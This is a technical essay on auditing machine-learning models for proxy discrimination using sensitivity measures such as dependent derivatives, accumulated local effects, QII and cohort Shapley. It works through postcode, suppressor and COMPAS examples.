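The most common *derivative-based global sensitivity measure* averages the squared derivative of the model's output with respect to an input. Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, present it as a refinement of the Morris method. That method starts from random points, moves one input at a time by a large step, and averages the resulting changes. For d inputs, it needs d + 1 model runs per starting point. Algorithmic differentiation can compute all the derivatives at a point with at most four to six times the computation of one run, however many inputs there are.

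When the inputs are independent, ν_j limits the total index. For an input spread evenly between 0 and 1,

total index of X_j ≤ ν_j/(π² Var(f))

For a Gaussian input X_j with variance σ², the total index is at most σ²ν_j/Var(f), where ν_j is the mean squared derivative of f with respect to X_j. A linear model reaches this bound exactly. The output can't vary much when only X_j varies if its derivative with respect to X_j is small. Since the first-order index of an independent input never exceeds its total index, both are zero if the derivative is zero everywhere. Engineers use this to screen out unimportant inputs.

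A large ν_j is much less informative than a small one. Suppose f = x₁ + 0.05 sin(40πx₂), with independent inputs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The second term oscillates rapidly with a small amplitude. It accounts for 1.5% of the variance, but its slopes are so steep that ν is 19.7 for x₂ and only 1 for x₁. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that rankings by ν_j resemble rankings by the total index only for linear or nearly linear models.

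### Where the guarantee fails

Lamboni (2026) notes that these inequalities fail for dependent inputs. In the postcode example, D has a derivative of zero and a total index of zero, but its first-order index is 0.81.

The link between the derivative and the total index still holds here. For jointly Gaussian variables, we can apply the limit among people who share the same values of all the other variables, replacing σ² with the variance that remains among them. For X this gives 0.19 × 1 = 0.19, which equals its total index. But a limit on the total index no longer limits the first-order index, which can be larger when variables are correlated. An auditor who screened variables by ν_j would therefore discard ethnicity at the start.

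### Differentiating through the dependence

In *Active subspace methods and derivative-based Shapley effects for functions with non-independent variables*, Lamboni and Kucherenko (2026) discuss essentially the postcode example, with any correlation ρ. They object that the gradient (1, 0) ignores the dependence between the variables. This is clearest when ρ is 1, since the two variables are then identical.

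Lamboni (2023), in *Derivative Formulas and Gradient of Functions with Non-Independent Variables*, derives a correction. For each variable, the analyst writes all the others as functions of that variable and some independent noise, which Lamboni calls a *dependency model*. The analyst then substitutes these functions into f and differentiates. For D, the dependency model is the Mara–Tarantola rewriting, X = 0.9D + 0.436Z, so the derivative of the score with respect to D is 0.9. For X, the dependency model expresses D in terms of X, but the score is still f = X, so the derivative is 1. We can call these *dependent derivatives*. In general, by the chain rule,

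dependent derivative for X_j = Σ_k (∂f/∂x_k) × (∂x_k/∂x_j)

The sum is over all variables. The second factor is 1 when k = j and otherwise comes from the dependency model. For Gaussian variables, it is Cov(X_k, X_j)/Var(X_j), the slope of the best-fit line for predicting X_k from X_j.

The square of 0.9 is 0.81, which is the first-order index of D. The two match because the average dependent derivative among people with the same D is the slope of E[f|D], and when the model is linear and both D and the score have a variance of 1, the squared slope is the share of variance that D predicts. In a non-linear model, the average squared derivative and the index can differ widely. If the score were X², the dependent derivative for D would be 1.8X, with an average square of 3.24, while the first-order index would be 0.66. To recover the index, the analyst has to average the derivatives at each value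 of D, integrate those averages over D to reconstruct E[f|D], and take its variance.

The correction also works for near-duplicate inputs. The models X₁, X₂ and 2X₁ − X₂ make nearly the same predictions, and their dependent derivatives are nearly the same too: (1, 0.99), (0.99, 1) and (1.01, 0.98). The correction removes the misleading minus sign in the third model's gradient.

An analyst can easily go wrong by fitting one dependency model and inverting it. If X = 0.9D + 0.436Z, D rises by 0.9 on average for each unit of X, but inverting the equation gives 1/0.9 = 1.11. With a correlation of 0.1, inverting would give 10 instead of 0.1. Lamboni shows that derivatives from a single dependency model change with the variable the analyst starts from, and argues for a separate model for each variable.

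The term "dependent gradient" can also mislead. Lamboni and Kucherenko reserve it for a different quantity, which they use to find the directions in which a function varies most. They obtain it by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix built from the dependency models. In the postcode example, it is about 50.1 for X and −49.9 for D. An auditor who took −49.9 as the importance of ethnicity would get both its size and its sign wrong.

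The dependent derivative is the right quantity, but it only compares people. A value of 0.9 means that the average score differs by 0.9 between people who are one unit apart in D. It does not mean that ethnicity causes anything, since a dependency model can be written in either direction.

### Multiplying the weights by the covariances

For a linear model with weights w, the correction amounts to multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix Σ, which lists the covariance of every pair of variables. Entry j of the product is

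(Σw)_j = Σ_k Cov(X_j, X_k) w_k = Cov(X_j, f)

Dividing this by Var(X_j) gives the dependent derivative for Gaussian variables. This is the calculation that Pattern used in the suppressor experiment.

In the basic suppressor example, x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d and the weights are (1, −1). If s and d each have a variance of 1, then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 1. The corrected weights are

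x₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

x₂: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

If x₂ stands for the patient's sex, the corrected weight of zero is right, whereas the Shapley effect was 0.25. Gjølbye and colleagues describe the correction as switching from a *backward* model, which recovers the signal from the inputs, to a *forward* model, which describes how the signal appears in the inputs. Here the signal appears at full strength in x₁ and not at all in x₂.

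To apply this to the postcode example, we add D as an input with a weight of zero. The corrected weights are 1 for X and 0.9 for D. The 0.9 is the covariance between ethnicity and the score, which an auditor could calculate from recorded scores without knowing any weights or gradients. In the linear case, then, a full correction makes the gradient unnecessary.

The corrected weights also miss nonlinear relationships. If the score were X², the corrected weight for D would be zero.

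### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues extend the covariance correction to non-linear models with a method they call *PatternLocal*. The analyst first approximates the model near one case by a linear model, using LIME, a version of SHAP or the gradient. The analyst then takes real data, gives more weight to records near the case, and calculates how each input covaries with the linear model's output ỹ:

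score of input j = Cov(x_j, ỹ)/(Var(ỹ) + λ)

Both the covariance and the variance use the weighted records. The constant λ keeps the estimates stable when few records are nearby. For images, the analyst can use patches instead of single pixels, which leaves fewer covariances to estimate.

The PatternLocal paper illustrates the method with a non-linear suppressor example in which x₃ is only noise. The components of the gradient always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance of x₃ with the linear approximation is the noise variance times this sum, so PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of zero. In a simulation with 2,500 cases, its average score for x₃ was almost zero, while LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave x₃ substantial importance.

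This derivation assumes that the inputs covary near the case as they do overall, which is not true of a small neighbourhood. If we keep only records within a short distance of the case in every direction, most of the correlation disappears, and the correction disappears with it. In the linear suppressor example, we can weight records with a bell curve centred on the case. If the curve has a standard deviation of 10, the suppressor's score is 1% of the size of x₁'s. With a standard deviation of 1 it is 50%, and with 0.1 it is 99%, almost the same as for the plain gradient. A narrow neighbourhood gives a more faithful description of the model around one case but removes less of the error the method is meant to fix.

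Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 64-by-64-pixel images with 40,000 images per dataset. Each image contains shapes like Tetris pieces against background noise. In some versions the noise is smoothed across neighbouring pixels, which turns some background pixels into suppressors. They trained neural networks to at least 90% accuracy and compared eleven methods, including two edge-detection filters that don't use the model. For each method, they measured the effort needed to move its importance map onto the true shape and the share of importance that fell outside the shape.

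| Task | Result for PatternLocal |
|---|---|
| Class depends on a combination of two shapes | clearly better than all the other methods |
| Shapes moved and rotated at random | clearly better than all the other methods |
| Shapes moved and rotated at random, with smoothed noise | much better than the other explanation methods, but no better than the edge filters and sometimes worse |

The edge filters do well because the shapes have sharp outlines. On brain scans with artificial lesions, which have softer edges, the filters failed in the examples shown and PatternLocal matched the lesions more closely.

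These results probably overstate how well PatternLocal would do in an audit. The researchers tuned every method on a separate set of images to bring its maps as close as possible to the known answers. This makes the comparison fair, but an auditor has no known answers. PatternLocal also needs enough data near each case, and for images it needs the same part of the object to appear in roughly the same place in each one. The tests show that it can discount suppressors in images, but they don't show whether it can find proxies, because neither dataset includes a protected attribute.

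### Accumulated local effects

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* stays close to the gradient's original purpose and corrects a different fault, the extrapolation caused by shuffling. The analyst divides the range of X_j into intervals that contain about equally many people, then calculates how much each person's prediction changes when X_j moves from the bottom to the top of their interval and everything else stays the same. Averaging these changes within each interval and summing the averages from left to right gives a curve, whose variance is the importance of X_j.

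The method changes each person's feature values only slightly, so the model is rarely evaluated far from its training data. The method also suits random forests because it uses small steps instead of derivatives. A random forest's predictions change in jumps and have a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

The averaged curve leaves out interactions. To include them, the analyst keeps each person's change separate, links the changes from neighbouring intervals into many curves, and takes the variance over all of them. The changes can be linked by rank, so that the smallest form one curve and the largest another. This exaggerates a feature's importance when the model's predictions are jagged, because the downward errors all end up in one curve and the upward errors in another. The alternative is to link the changes of people who are similar on the other features, which smooths out much of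 the noise.

For a linear model, the importance of X_j is w_j²Var(X_j), regardless of how X_j correlates with the other features. In the postcode example, X therefore scores 1 and D scores 0. The paper lists a score of zero for variables the model doesn't use as a desirable property. Conditional Shapley scores can be nonzero for such variables, which the paper calls a "severe drawback".

The main argument for accumulated local effects concerns what happens if the correlations between inputs change. If a model is f = X₁ + X₂ and its inputs have a strong negative correlation, the output hardly varies, so any scores that must sum to its variance will be close to zero for both inputs. Yet both inputs matter a great deal if somebody later controls them separately. This is a good reason for an engineer to prefer accumulated local effects. But an insurer's customers pay prices based on the correlations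 that exist now, and the method doesn't show what a postcode stands in for.

### Disentangled feature importance

*Disentangled feature importance*, proposed by Du and colleagues, does give credit to correlated stand-ins. It has three steps:

- Convert the features X into new variables Z that are independent of one another.
- Calculate the total index of each new variable, without dividing by the variance.
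- Return this importance to the original features, in proportion to the square of how fast each feature changes with each new variable.

For linear models with standardised Gaussian features, the result is a formula that Genizi published in 1993. It uses the square root of the covariance matrix, the symmetric matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. With D included as a feature, the postcode example becomes

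X = 0.847Z₁ + 0.531Z₂

D = 0.531Z₁ + 0.847Z₂

The score is X, so the importance of Z₁ is 0.847² = 0.718 and that of Z₂ is 0.531² = 0.282. Returning these to the original variables gives

X: 0.718 × 0.718 + 0.282 × 0.282 = 0.595

D: 0.718 × 0.282 + 0.282 × 0.718 = 0.405

These are the same as the Shapley effects, but the method doesn't have to average over feature orders. It has a similar weakness when the auditor includes redundant columns. If the insurer stores the postcode twice, the share of D falls from 0.405 to 0.273, compared with 0.27 for the Shapley effect.

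Du and colleagues define their measure for the relationship between features and outcomes, so an auditor of a fixed model should use the model's score in place of the outcome. With actual claims, the measure could give different results for two insurers that use the same pricing model. The shares would be 0.595 for X and 0.405 for D where claims follow road danger, and the reverse where claims follow ethnicity.

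Outside the linear case, the analyst must choose how to convert the features. Du and colleagues use *optimal transport*, which finds the conversion that changes the features as little as possible on average. They add blurring so that the method also works for categorical features. They stress that disentangled feature importance is a family of measures, because changing the definition of distance, the target distribution of Z or the amount of blurring changes what is measured. They therefore treat the blurring as part of the definition, report it, and repeat the analysis at several levels of blurring.

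The choice can matter a lot even in the postcode example. Their framework also covers conversions that take the variables in order, as in the Mara–Tarantola approach:

| Conversion to independent variables | X | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (square root of the covariance matrix) | 0.595 | 0.405 | 1 |
| In order, D first | 0.692 | 0.81 | 1.502 |
| In order, X first | 1 | 0.81 | 1.81 |

When D comes first, ethnicity scores higher than the only input the model uses. Two identical features have the same sensitivity. The symmetric conversion gives each of them half of the variance they predict. Du and colleagues' example converts the pair into one shared variable and one variable of pure noise, and gives each feature all of that variance.

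### What the corrections assume

The corrections give these results for the three main examples, with the two variables of each example in order:

| Score | Postcode: X, D | Near-duplicates, 2X₁ − X₂ | Suppressor, x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 2, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Dependent derivative | 1, 0.9 | 1.01, 0.98 | 0.5, 0 |
| Weights times covariances | 1, 0.9 | 1.01, 0.98 | 1, 0 |
| Accumulated local effects | 1, 0 | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
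| Disentangled importance (symmetric), share of variance | 0.595, 0.405 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.75, 0.25 |

Only the dependent derivative and the covariance correction detect the proxy without flagging the suppressor. Disentangled importance detects the proxy but, like the Shapley effect, gives a quarter of the importance to the patient's sex.

Every score that detects the proxy depends on an estimate of how D varies with the other variables. The postcode example assumes a known correlation of 0.9. If an auditor had to estimate the correlation from census data and got 0.7, the dependent derivative for D would be 0.7 and its disentangled importance would be 0.245, for the same model and customers.

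The form of the relationship between D and X matters as well as its strength. Suppose X = (D² − 1)/√2, so people at both extremes of D live in high-X areas. D then determines the score completely, but the correlation between D and X is zero. An auditor who assumed a Gaussian dependency model would get a dependent derivative of zero and wrongly conclude that the postcode was not acting as a proxy. Lamboni's 2022 paper describes more flexible ways to build a dependency model from a sample, such as fitting a joint distribution or estimating the quantiles of one variable at each value of another. These methods need more data, especially when there are many features.

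Even perfect knowledge of the joint distribution does not settle every number. A dependency model is unique only if the analyst fixes the order of the variables and the distribution of the noise. For example, we could build the noise in the postcode example from two independent standardised Gaussian variables, Z₁ and Z₂:

X = 0.9D + 0.436(Z₁ cos D + Z₂ sin D)

X and D have the same joint distribution as before, so no amount of data could distinguish the two versions. The average derivative at each value of D is still 0.9, because it is the slope of E[f|D]. But the derivatives for individual people now vary, and the average of their squares is 1 instead of 0.81. An auditor can therefore trust the average dependent derivative more than one person's dependent derivative or any score that squares the derivatives before averaging them.

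Derivatives also require a continuous variable, but most protected attributes, such as ethnicity, are categorical. For these attributes, the auditor has to go back to comparing group averages, which requires neither a gradient nor a dependency model.

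## Measuring the influence of an attribute the model never receives

Comparing group averages is also the simplest way to score an attribute that is not an input. It gives the first-order index of D, which is 0.81 in the postcode example. The calculation never changes an input, so it works on recorded predictions from a model that the auditor can't run.

For yes-or-no decisions, the index can look small even when groups fare very differently. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in another of the same size. Each group's approval rate differs from the overall rate of 0.5 by 0.1, so the variance between groups is 0.01. The variance of the decisions is 0.25, so the index is 4%. If the second group made up 5% of applicants, the same gap would give an index below 1%. An auditor should therefore report the group averages along with the index.

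### Fairness criteria as sensitivity indices

Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, show that several common fairness criteria amount to requiring that some sensitivity index of the attribute be zero. The criteria differ in which quantity the index describes and in what the auditor holds fixed:

- *Statistical parity* requires the output to be independent of the attribute. The matching measure is the first-order index of the score.
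- *Avoiding disparate treatment* requires people with the same inputs to get the same output, whatever their attribute. The measure is E[Var(f|X)], which becomes the total index of D when divided by Var(f).
- *Equality of odds* requires the output to be independent of the attribute among people with the same actual outcome Y. The measure is E[Var(E[f|D, Y]|Y)], the variance between groups among such people.
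- *Avoiding disparate mistreatment* requires equal error rates in every group. The measure is the first-order index of the model's error instead of its score.

We can calculate all four for the two insurers in the postcode example, who use the same score but face different claims. If the noise in the claims has a variance of 1 and we use squared error, the results for D are:

| Criterion | Claims follow road danger | Claims follow ethnicity |
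|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Avoiding disparate treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Equality of odds, as a share of Var(f) | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Avoiding disparate mistreatment | 0 | 0.001 |

Any model that doesn't receive D passes the disparate-treatment test. The test captures every possible influence of D only when D is independent of the inputs, contrary to what Bénesse and colleagues argue. Both insurers fail equality of odds by similar amounts. Chance affects claims, so among people with the same claims, those with a higher D still tend to live in areas with a higher X. Failing statistical parity or equality of odds is therefore not evidence of proxy use.

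Bénesse and colleagues use the term "bouncing effect" for influence that reaches the output only through other inputs, and measure it by the gap between an attribute's full and independent indices. They applied a version of this measure to a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult dataset, a benchmark of US census records for 48,842 people. Age had the largest gap. Much of the influence of sex also came through other variables, so removing sex from the inputs would not have made the predictions independent of it.

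### Why a zero index need not mean independence

The first-order index depends only on each group's average, so it is zero in the earlier example where everyone in one group pays £550, while half of the other group pays £450 and half pays £650.

The *Cramér–von Mises index* avoids this problem by comparing whole distributions. For each threshold t, the auditor records whether each person's price is at most t and calculates the variance of this yes-or-no variable between groups. The index is

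∫ Var(E[1{f ≤ t}|D]) dμ(t) / ∫ Var(1{f ≤ t}) dμ(t)

where 1{f ≤ t} is 1 if the price is at most t and 0 otherwise, and μ is the distribution of prices. If the two groups are the same size, nobody in the first group and half of the second pay £450 or less. The variance between groups is 0.0625 and the total variance is 0.1875, a ratio of one third. The ratio is the same at £550, and at £650 there is no variance because everyone pays that or less. The index is therefore one third.

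Another option is a kernel measure, which compares how similar people are in one variable with how similar they are in another. In *A preprocessing Shapley value-based approach to detect relevant and disparity prone features*, Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte use one, before any model is trained, to look for features likely to produce disparities. They measure how strongly each combination of features depends on the outcome labels, then use the Shapley formula to divide the total dependence among the features. The result is a warning about the training data, since a model trained later may not use the relationship.

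### When a surrogate replaces the model

Some indices require many queries. An auditor who can't make that many may calculate the indices from a metamodel, or *surrogate*. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (Panin, 2019) relates the surrogate's accuracy to the error in its Sobol' indices when inputs are independent. *When Global Sensitivity Analysis provides insights into Group Fairness* (Bénesse, 2022) extends this to dependent inputs and to other indices, including Shapley effects. Its bound on the error depends on the surrogate's mean squared error relative to Var(f).

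The ratio of these two quantities is not itself a valid limit. Suppose the model is X₁ + X₂, with independent standardised inputs, and the surrogate is 1.1X₁ + X₂. The mean squared error is 0.01 and the variance of the model is 2, so the ratio is 0.005. But the index of X₁ is 0.5 for the model and 1.21/2.21 = 0.548 for the surrogate, a difference of 0.048. The limit that does hold is the square root of the ratio:

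|index from f − index from f̂| ≤ √(E[(f − f̂)²]/Var(f))

Here f̂ is the surrogate, and the limit is 0.07. The limit follows from treating the centred scores as vectors. The first-order index is the squared cosine of the angle between the score vector and the nearest function of D. Replacing f with f̂ rotates the score vector by an angle whose sine is at most the square root above, so the squared cosine changes by at most that sine.

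Because of the square root, a surrogate whose squared error is only 2% of the model's variance can give indices that are wrong by up to 0.14. An auditor who gets an index of 0.05 for ethnicity from such a surrogate can't rule out a true value well above 0.1. But if the surrogate's index is exactly zero, the true index is at most 0.02, because only the part of the score that the surrogate misses can be related to ethnicity.

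### Removing the attribute from the other inputs

An auditor who can query the model freely can remove the information about an attribute from the inputs and see how the predictions change. Adler and colleagues alter the other features so that they no longer predict the attribute, run the unchanged model on the altered records, and measure the loss of accuracy, which they call *indirect influence*.

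For a numerical feature and two groups, the method replaces each person's value with the midpoint between the two groups' values at the same rank. If incomes are £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000 in one group and £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000 in the other, both groups' incomes become £25,000, £35,000 and £45,000. Income is then unrelated to group membership, but people keep their rank within their group. With more groups, the method uses the median of the groups' values at each rank. For a categorical feature, it evens out the share of each category across groups while changing as few records as possible. The auditor can also remove only part of the information, in steps from none to all. The name *gradient feature auditing* refers to these steps, not to gradient saliency.

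In the postcode example, removing D from X leaves 0.436Z, so the variance of the score falls from 1 to 0.19. The squared error increases by 0.81 for the insurer whose claims follow road danger and by 1.19 for the one whose claims follow ethnicity. The first insurer loses accuracy too, because the method removes every difference in X between ethnic groups, including real differences in road danger.

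Adler and colleagues tested the method on 6,000 artificial records in two classes. Feature A was the row number, which determined the class, and B and C were copies of A multiplied by 2 and −1. A decision tree trained on these records used only A, so B and C were unused variables. The comparison method, by Henelius and colleagues, randomises features to measure direct influence. The scores show how accurate the tree remained, so a lower score means more influence:

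| Feature | Randomising the feature | Removing its information from all features |
|---|---|---|
| A, used by the tree | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B = 2A, unused | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| C = −A, unused | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Random numbers | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the second method detects that B and C carry the information the tree uses. The random numbers show a small loss in accuracy because they also identify each row.

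Accuracy is a poor measure of influence if the model is inaccurate to begin with. On a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, ranking features by accuracy gave noisy results. Adler and colleagues got a smoother result by measuring *consistency*, the share of the model's original predictions that stay the same. Consistency suits an auditor better because the aim is to explain the model's decisions, whether or not they are correct.

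The method alters each feature separately, so it can't guarantee that it removes all information about a person's group. For example, two features might each have the same distribution in both groups, but rise together in one group and move in opposite directions in the other. The method would leave both features unchanged, although together they reveal a person's group. Altering features separately can also create unrealistic records.

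### Which inputs cause the difference between groups

*Quantitative input influence* (QII) scores the inputs that might act as proxies. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, start by choosing a quantity of interest Q, such as the share of women a model approves. The influence of input i is

Q(original records) − Q(records with input i redrawn at random)

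In one example, a moving company's hiring model receives both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. The model approves 20% of women. Randomising the gender column doesn't change that rate, but randomising lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%. The model therefore relies on lifting ability and not on gender, even though both are correlated with its decisions.

In one experiment, Datta and colleagues trained income classifiers on the Adult dataset with and without gender as an input. They then compared the QII of gender with its correlation with the predictions:

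| Classifier | QII with gender | QII without | Correlation with gender | Correlation without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.036 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Support vector machine | 0.044 | 0 | 0.220 | 0.218 |
| Decision tree | 0.023 | 0 | 0.213 | 0.215 |
| Random forest | 0.012 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.215 |

Deleting gender from the model's inputs reduced gender's Quantitative Input Influence (QII) to zero but left the correlation almost unchanged. The QII of an attribute the model never receives is always zero, as is its gradient.

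To find proxies, the auditor instead sets Q to the difference in approval rates between groups and calculates the influence of every input. On the Adult data, marital status had more influence than sex on the difference between men and women. In a model that predicted arrests from a survey of young Americans, drug history was correlated with race, but randomising it widened the racial gap. The model's use of drug history had therefore been narrowing the gap, and an auditor who deleted every input correlated with race would have made this disparity worse.

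QII shows which inputs produce a disparity, whereas the method of Adler and colleagues gives the attribute a single score covering every route by which it affects the output. They criticise QII's treatment of near-duplicate features. In the Adult data, marital status and household relationship carry much of the same information, but QII gave relationship less than half the influence of marital status. QII measures how much the model uses each feature, so its scores depend on how the model happens to divide weight between such features. Redrawing one of them at random can also produce impossible combinations, such as a husband who has never married.

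### Cohort Shapley

*Cohort Shapley* scores unused attributes without altering any records. Mase and colleagues explain one person's prediction by comparing that person with progressively more similar people in the data:

1. Average the predictions for everyone.
2. Choose a variable, keep only the people who match the target person on it, and average their predictions. Credit the change in the average to that variable.
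3. Add the other variables one at a time in the same way, until the remaining people match the target on all of them.
4. Repeat for every order of the variables and average each variable's credits.

Their example has three variables that are each 0 or 1. The score is x₁ − 2x₂, and x₃ is an unused attribute. The data contain one person for each combination of values except (1, 1, 0), which is impossible. For the person with (0, 0, 0), matching on x₃ first gives:

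| Variables matched | People remaining | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | −0.43 | |
| x₃ | 3 | −0.33 | +0.10 |
| x₃ and x₁ | 2 | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| x₃, x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0.00 | +1.00 |

The unused x₃ changes the average only when it comes first, which happens in two of the six orders, so its score is about 0.03. The scores of x₁ and x₂ are −0.55 and 0.95. The three scores add up to 0.43, the difference between this person's score and the overall average. If the data also included a person with (1, 1, 0), the variables would be independent and x₃'s score would be zero.

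Cohort Shapley needs only recorded predictions, so it works on proprietary models. It is also harder to manipulate than LIME and SHAP because it never uses artificial records. Mase and colleagues cite evidence that a model can discriminate against real people yet appear fair under LIME and SHAP by giving harmless predictions for the artificial records those methods create.

The auditor has to decide what counts as a match. For continuous variables such as age, this usually means sorting people into bands. Wide bands treat quite different people as similar, while narrow bands leave few people to average, so the results are noisy. Mase and colleagues accept having to choose the bands because people can inspect and dispute them more easily than a second black box that estimates the missing distributions.

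### The COMPAS results

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, including their COMPAS scores, which did not use race as an input. Mase and colleagues analysed the 5,278 Black and White defendants, using race, gender, age band, number of prior arrests and whether the charge was a felony. The outcome was whether police arrested the person again within two years.

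COMPAS places defendants in ten risk bands. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, count bands 5 to 10 as a prediction that the person will reoffend. Race raised this prediction for every Black defendant, by an average of 0.067, and lowered it for every White defendant, by an average of 0.101.

They also examined the *residual*, which is the outcome minus the prediction. It is −1 for someone whom the tool wrongly expected to reoffend, 1 for someone whom it wrongly expected not to, and 0 otherwise. The average effects of race and gender on the residual were:

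| Group | Effect of race | Effect of gender |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 0.054 | −0.001 |
| Black defendants | −0.036 | 0.001 |
| Men | −0.001 | 0.020 |
| Women | 0.003 | −0.082 |

Black defendants reoffended less often than predicted, and White defendants more often. Women also reoffended less often than predicted, by a wider margin. Mase and colleagues checked the effects of race by recalculating them 1,000 times with random weights on the records. The effects remained clearly different from zero, both overall and among men and women separately.

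The race effects are almost the same as the plain average residuals, which are 0.054 for White defendants and −0.035 for Black defendants. Comparing these averages would have been enough for the overall result, but cohort Shapley also gives a score for each defendant.

### Disputes over COMPAS

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to have been rated high risk, and White defendants who did reoffend were more likely to have been rated low risk. Critics, including researchers at the company behind COMPAS, replied that a fair comparison looks at people with the same prediction and asks how many reoffend. Mase and colleagues give an identity, due to Alexandra Chouldechova, that explains why both sides could be right:

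FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk prediction, FNR is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk prediction, and PPV is the share of people with a high-risk prediction who reoffend. Suppose PPV is 60% and FNR is 40% in both groups. If 50% of one group and 40% of the other reoffend, their FPRs are 40% and 27% respectively. An imperfect tool can't equalise PPV, FNR and FPR across groups whose reoffending rates differ.

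Critics also questioned whether the pretrial defendants in ProPublica's data were at the stage of the legal process for which COMPAS was designed. Mase and colleagues accept that the data are probably inadequate for judging the tool's merits, but use them because they are a familiar benchmark. The outcome variable also measures arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the true gap between prediction and behaviour is larger than the residuals.

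Researchers also disagree about how race is related to the scores. According to Mase and colleagues, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues found no evidence that COMPAS depends on race except through age and criminal history. They also found that a model using only age would produce the same racial differences in error rates. Bénesse and colleagues analysed COMPAS with Cramér–von Mises indices and concluded that the score made virtually no use of ethnicity, but that race influenced its errors. The two sets of results may be compatible, because if about half the predictions are positive, the difference of 0.168 between the average race effects corresponds to less than 3% of the variance of the predictions, which looks negligible as an index.

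The residuals are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because they depend on turning a risk score into a yes-or-no prediction. Suppose a tool estimates everyone's risk exactly, and we predict reoffending for anyone with a risk above 50%. People with a 60% risk have an average residual of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and people with a 40% risk have an average residual of 0.4. A group with more high-risk members would then have a lower average residual, even though every risk estimate was correct.

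Residuals are more informative for a numerical score. In the postcode example, the average residual at a given D is zero for the insurer whose claims follow road danger. For the insurer whose claims follow ethnicity, it is D/0.9 − 0.9D = 0.21D, because ethnicity predicts claims beyond what the postcode captures.

### Including the attribute together with its proxy

As with Shapley effects, including correlated variables lowers the attribute's cohort Shapley score. In the postcode example, a person with D = 1 gets a score of 0.9 for D if D is the only variable, 0.45 if the auditor also includes X, and 0.3 if the auditor adds a second copy of X. Mase and colleagues acknowledge this objection and attribute it to Kumar and colleagues.

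An auditor can report the attribute's credit when it is added first and when it is added last, as well as the average over all orders. When the attribute is added first, its credit is the average prediction for its group minus the overall average, and no other variable can dilute that credit. When it is added last, its credit is the difference that remains among people who match on every other variable. In the postcode example, these credits are 0.9 and 0.

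Some dilution may be intentional. An auditor might regard prior arrests as a legitimate reason for a higher risk score and want to set aside the racial differences that prior arrests explain. Averaging over all orders sets aside only part of those differences, because it still gives race a share of the overlap. Comparing people with the same number of prior arrests is a clearer way to exclude them.

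### When nobody has recorded the attribute

All these methods need data on the attribute, which companies often don't collect. An auditor can instead ask a random sample of customers for it. With 500 people in each of two groups and approval rates of 60% and 40%, the gap of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The estimate could still be wrong if people who decline to answer differ from those who respond.

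A common alternative is to use the ethnic make-up of each person's area, as the FCA did. This can exaggerate the relationship. Suppose two areas have equal populations. In the first, 80% of residents belong to an ethnic minority and everyone pays £600. In the second, 20% do and everyone pays £500. Prices differ by £100 between the areas, but minority residents pay only £60 more on average than the others (£580 compared with £520). In the postcode example, the average D in each area is 0.9X, which predicts the score perfectly, whereas a person's own D predicts 81% of its variance.

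The auditor can correct for this by weighting each price by the area's minority share, as in the calculation of the £580 average. The correction is accurate only if prices within an area are unrelated to ethnicity. If the insurer also uses occupation, and minority residents tend to have occupations that raise their price, the weighted averages will miss that part of the difference.

Guessing ethnicity from another source, such as names, can instead make the index too low. If the guesses correlate at 0.7 with actual ethnicity and their errors are unrelated to the postcode, the index falls from 0.81 to 0.81 × 0.7² = 0.40.

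When the auditor is unsure how the attribute relates to the inputs, they can calculate the index for a range of plausible relationships. If the correlation between D and X is between 0.7 and 0.95, the index of D is between 0.49 and 0.90. Bénesse proposes a more formal version, *second-level* sensitivity analysis, which measures how much an index varies as the assumed distribution of the inputs changes.

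Collecting the attribute also creates a privacy risk, because published results can reveal information about individuals. Datta and colleagues add random noise to the results to protect people, but small groups need more of it. They considered a measure of group disparity no longer useful if the noise exceeded 0.005. In the Adult data, this almost never happened for the 3,124 Black people, but it happened 8% of the time for the 311 Native Americans and 13% for the 271 people recorded as "Other".

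## Separating proxy use from correlation

To establish proxy use, an auditor needs data on actual outcomes, such as insurance claims, as well as a measure of how much information a price carries about a protected attribute.

### How a model infers an attribute it never receives

Let μ(x, d) be the average claims cost of people who have inputs x and belong to group d, and let P(d|x) be the share of people with inputs x who belong to group d. An accurate model trained without D predicts the average cost of everyone with inputs x, which is

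μ(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) P(d|x)

The model fits the average claims of people with inputs x, and each group d contributes to that average in proportion to its share of those people, P(d|x). The fit therefore depends on P(d|x), even though the model never calculates it explicitly.

Suppose people in one group claim £400 a year and people in the other claim £600, wherever they live. The model charges 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = £560 in a postcode where 80% of residents belong to the second group, and £440 in a postcode where 20% do. The postcode itself has no effect on claims, so the whole £120 difference comes from implicitly inferring each person's group.

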